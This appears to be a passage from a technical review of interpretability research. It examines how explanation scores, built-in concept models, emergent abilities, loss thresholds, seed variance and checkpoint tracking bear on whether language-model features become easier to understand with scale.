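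Later work has mostly scored explanations of latents. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses two simpler tests besides predicting activations. In detection, a language model is given an explanation and picks the passages that fit it. In fuzzing, it judges whether marked tokens fit the explanation. Better explainer models raised scores, but the gain levelled off, and Claude and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did about equally well. A somewhat stronger explainer may therefore not change the scores for latents much.

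The largest dictionary for Gemma 2 9B had the highest scores, so comparisons of model sizes need to hold dictionary size fixed here too. Differences between model families can also distort these comparisons. In one comparison, neurons in Gemma 2 9B scored 0.62 and 0.59 on two tests, while those in Llama 3.1 8B, a model of nearly the same size, scored 0.55 and 0.53.

Small samples are another source of error. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), a language model judged about a fifth of latents interpretable for each of three dictionary designs. A pilot with 200 latents per design had suggested that one design did better on rare latents, but the advantage disappeared with 1,000 latents per design. For a rate of 20 per cent, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points with 200 latents and 2.5 with 1,000. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in automated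 scores to choices in the scoring pipeline.

High scores also need controls, because a scoring model, like the people in the image task, might find the right answer without understanding the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes a way to check this by training one scorer with the explanations and another with blanks in their place. The explanations can't account for anything the second scorer predicts correctly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the most confident of GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons had high error rates and little or no causal effect. Since dictionaries for untrained transformers can also score well, a high average score is only weak evidence that a model's features are easy to understand.

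### Models built to be interpretable

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, tries to build clear features in during training. In Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, each model writes the hidden state that determines its output as a sum of three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here *k* combines named concepts from a fixed list of more than 33,000, *u* combines further concepts that the model learns on its own, and ε is the remainder. The company labelled the training text with the named concepts. The last step of the model is linear, so the score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of contributions from the three parts.

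Madsen and colleagues trained both autoregressive models, which write from left to right, and diffusion language models. They varied the computation used for training about a thousandfold and measured four things:

- **Concept loss:** the error in detecting which named concepts a passage contains.
- **Independence loss:** the statistical overlap between the named and the discovered parts.
- **Contribution:** the share of the token scores that comes from concepts and not from the remainder.
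- **Alignment:** a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens that a concept promotes match its name.

They fitted each measure *m* first to training compute *C*, and then to the number of parameters *P* and training tokens *D*:

m = e ± A · C^−β

m = e ± (A₁ · P^−a + A₂ · D^−b)

where *e* is the limit that the measure approaches. All four measures improved with compute in both kinds of model. The table gives the exponents for the diffusion models, and compares predictions from the small models with the values for Steerling-8B, the company's model with 8 billion parameters:

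| Measure | β (compute) | a (parameters) | b (tokens) | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.054 | 0.427 | 1.255 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 0.217 | 0.904 | 0.659 | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Contribution | 0.134 | 0.441 | 2.077 | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment | 0.349 | 0.022 | 0.346 | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

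For the autoregressive models, the compute exponents were 0.385, 0.279, 0.212 and 0.099. Doubling the compute removes about 4 per cent of the distance to the limit when the exponent is 0.054, and about 23 per cent when it is 0.385. The exponents depend heavily on the limit, which often couldn't be estimated precisely from the small models, so the differences between the two kinds of model are uncertain.

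Over the range of the experiment, the number of parameters affected concept loss more than the number of training tokens did, even though the token term has the larger exponent. The token term shrinks so fast that little of it is left after moderate training. Parameters also had the stronger effect on independence loss, while alignment depended mainly on the number of training tokens.

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) presents these results as a reversal of the usual expectation that larger models are harder to interpret. But training directly reduces concept loss and independence loss, and another training objective raises contribution, so it isn't surprising that larger models do better on these measures. Alignment is the only measure without its own training objective, and it hardly improves when a model has more parameters but is trained on the same amount of text.

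The absolute values are also hard to judge. If a passage contains 10 of the 33,000 concepts and the loss is averaged over the whole list, a detector that ignored the passage and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.003, not far above Steerling-8B's 0.002. The measured independence loss was better than the compute formula predicted but much worse than the formula based on parameters and tokens predicted, although the second formula fitted the small models better.

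Madsen and colleagues argue that their design avoids superposition because every concept has its own direction. But the 33,000 directions must still overlap, because the hidden state has far fewer dimensions. Wider models have less overlap, which may explain some of the improvement with size, and Guide Labs suggests something similar. The smallest models, with about 10 million parameters, are also an unusual starting point for a trend, because the part that handles concepts takes up 89 per cent of the model, compared with 4 per cent at 8 billion parameters.

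The developer chose the measures and applied them itself, so an independent replication would be valuable. Even if the results hold, they show that a company can train larger models to have clear concepts, not what happens to the features of ordinary models as they get larger.

### Comparing like with like

These results conflict much less once we separate them by what the researchers tested and how:

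| Unit | Measure | As models get larger |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in vision models | People choose between two images | No clear change |
| Neurons in language models | GPT-4 explains, a model predicts | Scores fall |
| Latents in vision models | People point and name | Only one pair of sizes tested |
| Named concepts built in during training | The developer's four measures | All improve with compute |

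The only comparison of latents across model sizes is between ViT-S and ViT-B. ViT-B scored higher on pointing and agreement and about the same on plausibility, but its dictionary was also twice as large. We therefore don't know whether latents become easier to understand as models grow.

The falling scores for neurons in language models are compatible with the growing selectivity of Rosetta neurons, because an average can fall while the clearest neurons improve. In an invented example, 5 per cent of a small model's 100,000 neurons score 0.8 and the rest score 0.1. In a larger model with a million neurons, 2 per cent score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1. The average falls from 0.135 to 0.116, even though the number of clear neurons rises from 5,000 to 20,000 and they score higher.

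The disagreement between the vision and language results is harder to explain. It could reflect a real difference between the models, such as language having sparser features, or a difference between the tests. In the vision test, people only had to tell images that activated a neuron very strongly from images that activated it very weakly, while GPT-4's explanations were judged by how well they could be used to predict a neuron's activation on each token. Running the same test on neurons in both kinds of model, over a similar range of sizes, would help distinguish between these explanations.

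The vision results count against a steady rise in interpretability beyond InceptionV1. They don't rule out Olah's curve, because newer image models could have already passed its peak and moved on to alien concepts, and Colin and colleagues do suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features. But unless someone specifies in advance where the peak should be, a rise, a fall and a flat line all fit some part of the curve.

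## Jumps and gradual change in ability and during training

Some language models can do tasks at which smaller models of the same family do no better than chance. If a task depends on a particular feature, a sudden gain in ability might mean that the feature has appeared, and researchers would notice the gain far more easily than a new latent among millions. They can use gains this way only if the gains really are sudden and something new appears inside the network at the same time.

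### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Performance stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance, so extending the curve for smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

In their examples, abilities appeared at a wide range of model sizes. GPT-3 began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters. Gopher, a DeepMind model, first beat chance on a test of truthfulness at 280 billion. No version of GPT-3 or Chinchilla beat chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, but Google's PaLM did at 540 billion.

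The same ability can appear at different model sizes. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Gopher needed 280 billion parameters to do clearly better than guessing, while Chinchilla did so with 70 billion and about the same training compute. Wei and colleagues mostly plot ability against compute, which rises with parameter count in most model families, so readers can't use their curves to separate the effect of size from that of longer training.

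### How the choice of metric creates jumps

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the share of correct answers is the per-token accuracy to the tenth power:

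| Accuracy per token | Share of answers wholly right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 per cent |
| 0.8 | 11 per cent |
| 0.95 | 60 per cent |

Someone who scored only whole answers would conclude that the first model can't do the task, although it gets half the tokens right.

The same arithmetic works on real scores. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite accuracies on three-digit addition of 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the accuracy per digit is the cube root, or about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. Accuracy per digit therefore rises by 0.64 per tenfold increase in parameters over the first interval and 0.44 over the second, so the improvement doesn't speed up. This calculation is rough, because some sums have four digits and a missed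 carry can make several digits wrong. But it agrees with Quanta Magazine's report that larger models in a study by Schaeffer and colleagues got more of the digits right.

Multiple-choice scoring can create a jump too. If a model's probability for one wrong option stays at 0.35 while its probability for the right option rises from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.4, its answer changes from wrong to right only at the last step.

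Wei and colleagues had already noticed that, on six tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved at sizes where the usual scores were still flat. But they considered harsh scoring an incomplete explanation, because it doesn't explain why a model's intermediate reasoning steps suddenly become better than chance, or why jumps also occur on classification tasks. The multiple-choice example partly addresses the objection about classification, since multiple-choice questions don't need long answers.

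When the scoring method explains a jump in ability, the jump is poor evidence that the model has gained a new feature. A model that adds badly may already represent each digit of the sum, but with so much interference that it often gets one wrong.

### Thresholds in the pretraining loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted ability against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints (copies saved during training) on 12 benchmarks.

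On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. On these, models of all three sizes stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size.

To find out whether scoring explained the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability that the models gave to the right option also stayed at chance level until the loss reached the threshold. A second metric, the Brier score, did improve earlier. It adds up the squared errors of the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better, and a model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 gets

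0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

Harsh metrics can hide progress, but a smooth metric like the Brier score can also improve when a model hasn't learned to answer anything. On four-option questions whose right answers are evenly spread across the options, a model that always puts 0.7 on option A and 0.1 on each of the others has an average score of 1.02. It can improve to 0.75 by spreading its guesses evenly, but the average probability it gives to the right option stays at 0.25.

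This is good evidence that scoring doesn't explain every threshold. But it covers only the exams, so exact-match scoring could still explain the threshold on GSM8K. Scores rose gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the curve has a corner rather than a jump, much like the loss curve at the critical width in toy networks.

A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size when the amount of training text is fixed. If the loss follows

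L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where N is the number of parameters and L∞ is the floor, the ability should appear at the size where L reaches 2.2. To take invented values, let the floor be 1.7, the exponent α 0.3, and the loss 2.7 at 1 billion parameters. Reaching 2.2 means halving the distance to the floor, which takes 2^(1/0.3), or about ten times as many parameters. With more training text, a smaller model could reach the same loss. The value 2.2 applies only to this mixture of text and this way of splitting it into tokens.

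Du and colleagues suspect that the four tasks with a common threshold are harder than the other eight. This threshold is weak evidence that all four need a single feature, because the benchmarks are two kinds of task in two languages and the study measured only behaviour.

### Models of one size with different abilities

Most curves of ability against model size use one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) did many training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

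In one experiment they trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs formed two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. As size increased, the most common score jumped from low to high at one point. The average score rose more gradually. The share of runs with at least 20 per cent accuracy also rose more gradually, with one exception.

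Suppose failed runs score 5 per cent and successful ones 85 per cent, and the share of runs that succeed rises from 30 to 70 per cent between two model sizes. The average score then rises from 29 to 61 per cent. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 49 per cent chance of seeing a jump from 5 to 85, a 42 per cent chance of seeing no change, and a 9 per cent chance of seeing the ability disappear.

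Zhao and colleagues still found the groups when they replaced exact match with a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so exact-match scoring alone does not explain the split.

The models also had a real size threshold, but it was at a smaller size than the jump in the most common score. Highly successful runs first appeared, abruptly, when the models reached three layers or a width of two attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens). Models with one layer added numbers of the trained lengths perfectly but never learned to add longer ones, at any width. Researchers who plot only one run per size can't distinguish the size at which an ability becomes possible from the size at which it becomes likely.

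To test language models, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and gave the last attention layer and the language model head new random weights. They then trained 80 versions of each model on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the smaller model's versions split into one group scoring near 0 per cent and another scoring 25 per cent or more, while the larger model's versions all scored around 25 per cent or higher. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the versions near 0 had not learned to answer in the required format. The gap therefore reflects whether versions learned the format, and is little evidence about features for history or law. All versions of each model also started with mostly the same weights, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much full pretraining runs differ.

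A grammar experiment gives an example of the two groups. Models were trained to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training questions fitted two rules, one based on sentence structure and one on word order. The rules give different results for a sentence like "The unicorn that can swim does sleep", where the first auxiliary verb is not the main one. Three-layer models' accuracy on such sentences clustered around 70 per cent. With six layers, most runs scored 100 per cent and some scored 0.

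The runs that scored 0 per cent had thoroughly learned the other rule. Those models might still represent which verb is the main one without using that information to form questions, but accuracy can't show whether they do.

### Induction heads and grammar

The best-known internal change that coincides with a change in ability is the formation of induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If "Maria" appears again after "Maria Lopez", the head raises the score of "Lopez" as the next word. In the usual mechanism, a head in an earlier layer records the preceding token at each position. The induction head then attends to a token whose recorded predecessor matches the current token.

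Minniti and colleagues summarise the finding that induction heads emerge during training together with a jump in in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) note that the loss has at least one earlier sudden drop. They also cite Chen and colleagues (2024), who found that attention patterns that follow the grammatical structure of sentences similarly appeared during a brief drop in the loss.

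Both changes were abrupt and coincided with an improvement in prediction. But they were changes in mechanisms, and a mechanism can form later than the features it uses. The induction head, for example, relies on a feature such as "the previous token was Maria". A model could have had that feature for some time before a later head used it, in which case the jump would mark only the time when the last part of the mechanism formed.

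Induction heads could also matter for the abilities that Wei and colleagues collected. Many of their tests put a few worked examples in the prompt. Krakauer and colleagues mention the argument that some emergent abilities arise because larger models are predictably better at using such examples. If so, a model could suddenly do well on an unfamiliar task without gaining any feature specific to it.

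### Changes hidden in a smooth loss

Kangaslahti and colleagues looked for abrupt changes that the average loss hides. Their method, POLCA, divides each change in the loss among directions in the space of the network's parameters. If the parameters move by Δθ in one step, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss on one token, then

change in loss ≈ Σ (b · ∇L)(b · Δθ), summed over directions b

plus a correction for curvature. Suppose the gradient is −2 along one direction and 1 along another, and the step is 0.1 along both. The first direction lowers the loss by 0.2 and the second raises it by 0.1, so the total falls by only 0.1. A sharp fall along one direction can go unnoticed if changes along others offset it. The researchers add up these contributions over training and group tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

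They first applied POLCA to a transformer with 9 million parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, because the model learned each position at a different time, but it didn't separate the digits that require a carry. The best of these groups contained only 51 per cent carries, compared with 97 per cent for the best POLCA group. POLCA has more chances to find a nearly pure group because it forms separate groups for each direction, but a group with 90 per cent carries already appeared along the second direction. The model evidently learned something specific to carrying that had little visible effect on the loss for those digits.

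How abruptly it learned this is less clear. Kangaslahti and colleagues count a group as having a hidden breakthrough if its curves accelerate most, on average, after the overall loss has levelled off at about step 1,000. By this rule, 36 per cent of the POLCA groups had one, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. But even a very gentle curve has a point of greatest acceleration. The count therefore shows that some changes came late, but the shapes of the individual curves are needed to show whether they were sudden.

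In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups of tokens that matched points of grammar. One group consisted of the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that restate the preceding noun but rose for similar phrases in lists. For some groups, the loss along a direction changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth. This is decent evidence that models, at least very small ones, can learn suddenly without a visible jump in ability. However, POLCA's directions are in parameter space rather than activation space, so the changes don't correspond one for one to features.

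Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a change in behaviour that isn't visible in the loss. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Early in training, its output changed from fragments to real words, and statistics such as average word length and the number of correct words shifted together.

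Hong and Hong regard this as a real reorganisation, because their statistics don't depend on a cut-off for passing a task. But a word counts as correct only if every character is right, and the same kind of scoring makes arithmetic ability seem to jump. If the chance of getting each character right rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the share of correct five-letter words rises from 17 to 59 per cent. Gradual improvement could therefore account for much of the transition.

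### Following features across checkpoints

These measurements can't identify individual features, but learned dictionaries can if they are trained on successive checkpoints of one model. Both SAE-Track and *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-training* follow features across checkpoints.

A crosscoder is well suited to tracking a feature during training because it can give each latent one direction per checkpoint. If the lengths of a latent's directions at four checkpoints are 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1, the feature probably grew mostly between the second and the third. Comparing these lengths with the model's scores on a task would show whether the ability improved at the same time.

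Checkpoint spacing limits how precisely we can date a feature. If checkpoints are 10,000 steps apart, a feature that formed in 100 steps looks the same as one that took 9,000. The crosscoder's bias toward shared latents also makes late or short-lived features the easiest to miss. Training a separate dictionary for each checkpoint avoids this bias, but then some latents will appear or disappear just because each dictionary started from a different random initialization.

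### Why training time can't stand in for model size

Like a smaller model, an early checkpoint of a large model has a higher loss than the finished model. Studying checkpoints also takes much less compute than studying a series of models, so researchers might hope to learn about the effects of size from a single model's training. The results of Du and colleagues offer some support for this, because models with equal loss had similar scores regardless of how they reached that loss.

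Two networks with the same score can still have different features. An early checkpoint of a wide network may lack a feature because it has been trained on too few examples. A small, fully trained network with the same average loss may lack that feature because it has no room for it, or may represent it with heavy interference.

Longer training also can't always make up for a lack of size. In the addition experiment, a three-layer model learned to add longer numbers, but one layer is never enough. Someone who watched only the three-layer model train couldn't have known this.

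Intermediate checkpoints also differ from finished models because they haven't reached the low learning rate that usually ends training. Du and colleagues therefore also trained 28 smaller models separately, each with a complete schedule. These models' scores largely followed the same curves as the checkpoints' scores, so the schedule seems to matter little for benchmark scores, but nobody has made the same comparison for features.

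Models of different sizes learn tasks in a similar order, so training may be a reasonable guide to which features come late. But we can't use it to determine the size at which they first appear.

### What would link an ability to a feature

A model can gain an ability without gaining a feature. It may read its existing features with less interference, combine them in a new way, or learn the format of the answer. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Snell and colleagues (2024) in which some abilities appeared in smaller models after extra training on the task. This suggests the smaller models had the capacity for the task, but their original training text had too few examples of it.

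The internal change can also come before the jump. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and much later begins to solve new ones. According to Hong and Hong's review of this research, the relevant circuits can form gradually while accuracy stays flat, and accuracy jumps once they are strong enough.

A new feature need not produce a jump in performance. If it is rarely useful, its effect on the average loss is too small to notice. If a task needs three features together, the first two may not visibly change the score. Other features may already supply the same information, or later layers may not use the new one. Minniti and colleagues also point out that we can't tell from a jump in a task score whether the network learned one reusable computation or several partial ones.

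Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word "emergence" for when success on a task comes with new, simpler internal representations. They don't require the change to be sudden. The closest they come to an example involving size is unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on convolutional networks. As a network grows, its loss on new data can fall, rise and then fall again. Guth and Ménard found that the peak of this curve coincides with a change in how the network's weights vary across directions, from an exponential decline to a power law. This is evidence that the network reorganises internally, but it doesn't identify any feature.

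Comparing models that differ only in their seed, with the same size, data and length of training, would be a much better test. Researchers could take the six-layer models from the grammar experiment and train a probe on each to identify the main verb. If the probes succeeded only in models that form questions correctly, that would link the ability to the feature. If they succeeded equally well in models that form questions incorrectly, the difference in ability would have to come from how the models use the feature.

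The next step would be to intervene on the feature. Removing its direction from a successful model should make the model fail, while removing another direction of similar strength should not. Strengthening the feature in a failing model might make the model succeed, if its later layers can use the feature. Researchers could also use closely spaced checkpoints to check that the feature never appears after the ability.

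To test the effect of model size, researchers would repeat all this at several sizes, with dozens of seeds at each. If models fail because they lack the feature, the share of runs that have it should rise with size along with the share that succeed. If nearly every small model already has the feature but few succeed, the feature's appearance can't explain the jump in ability.
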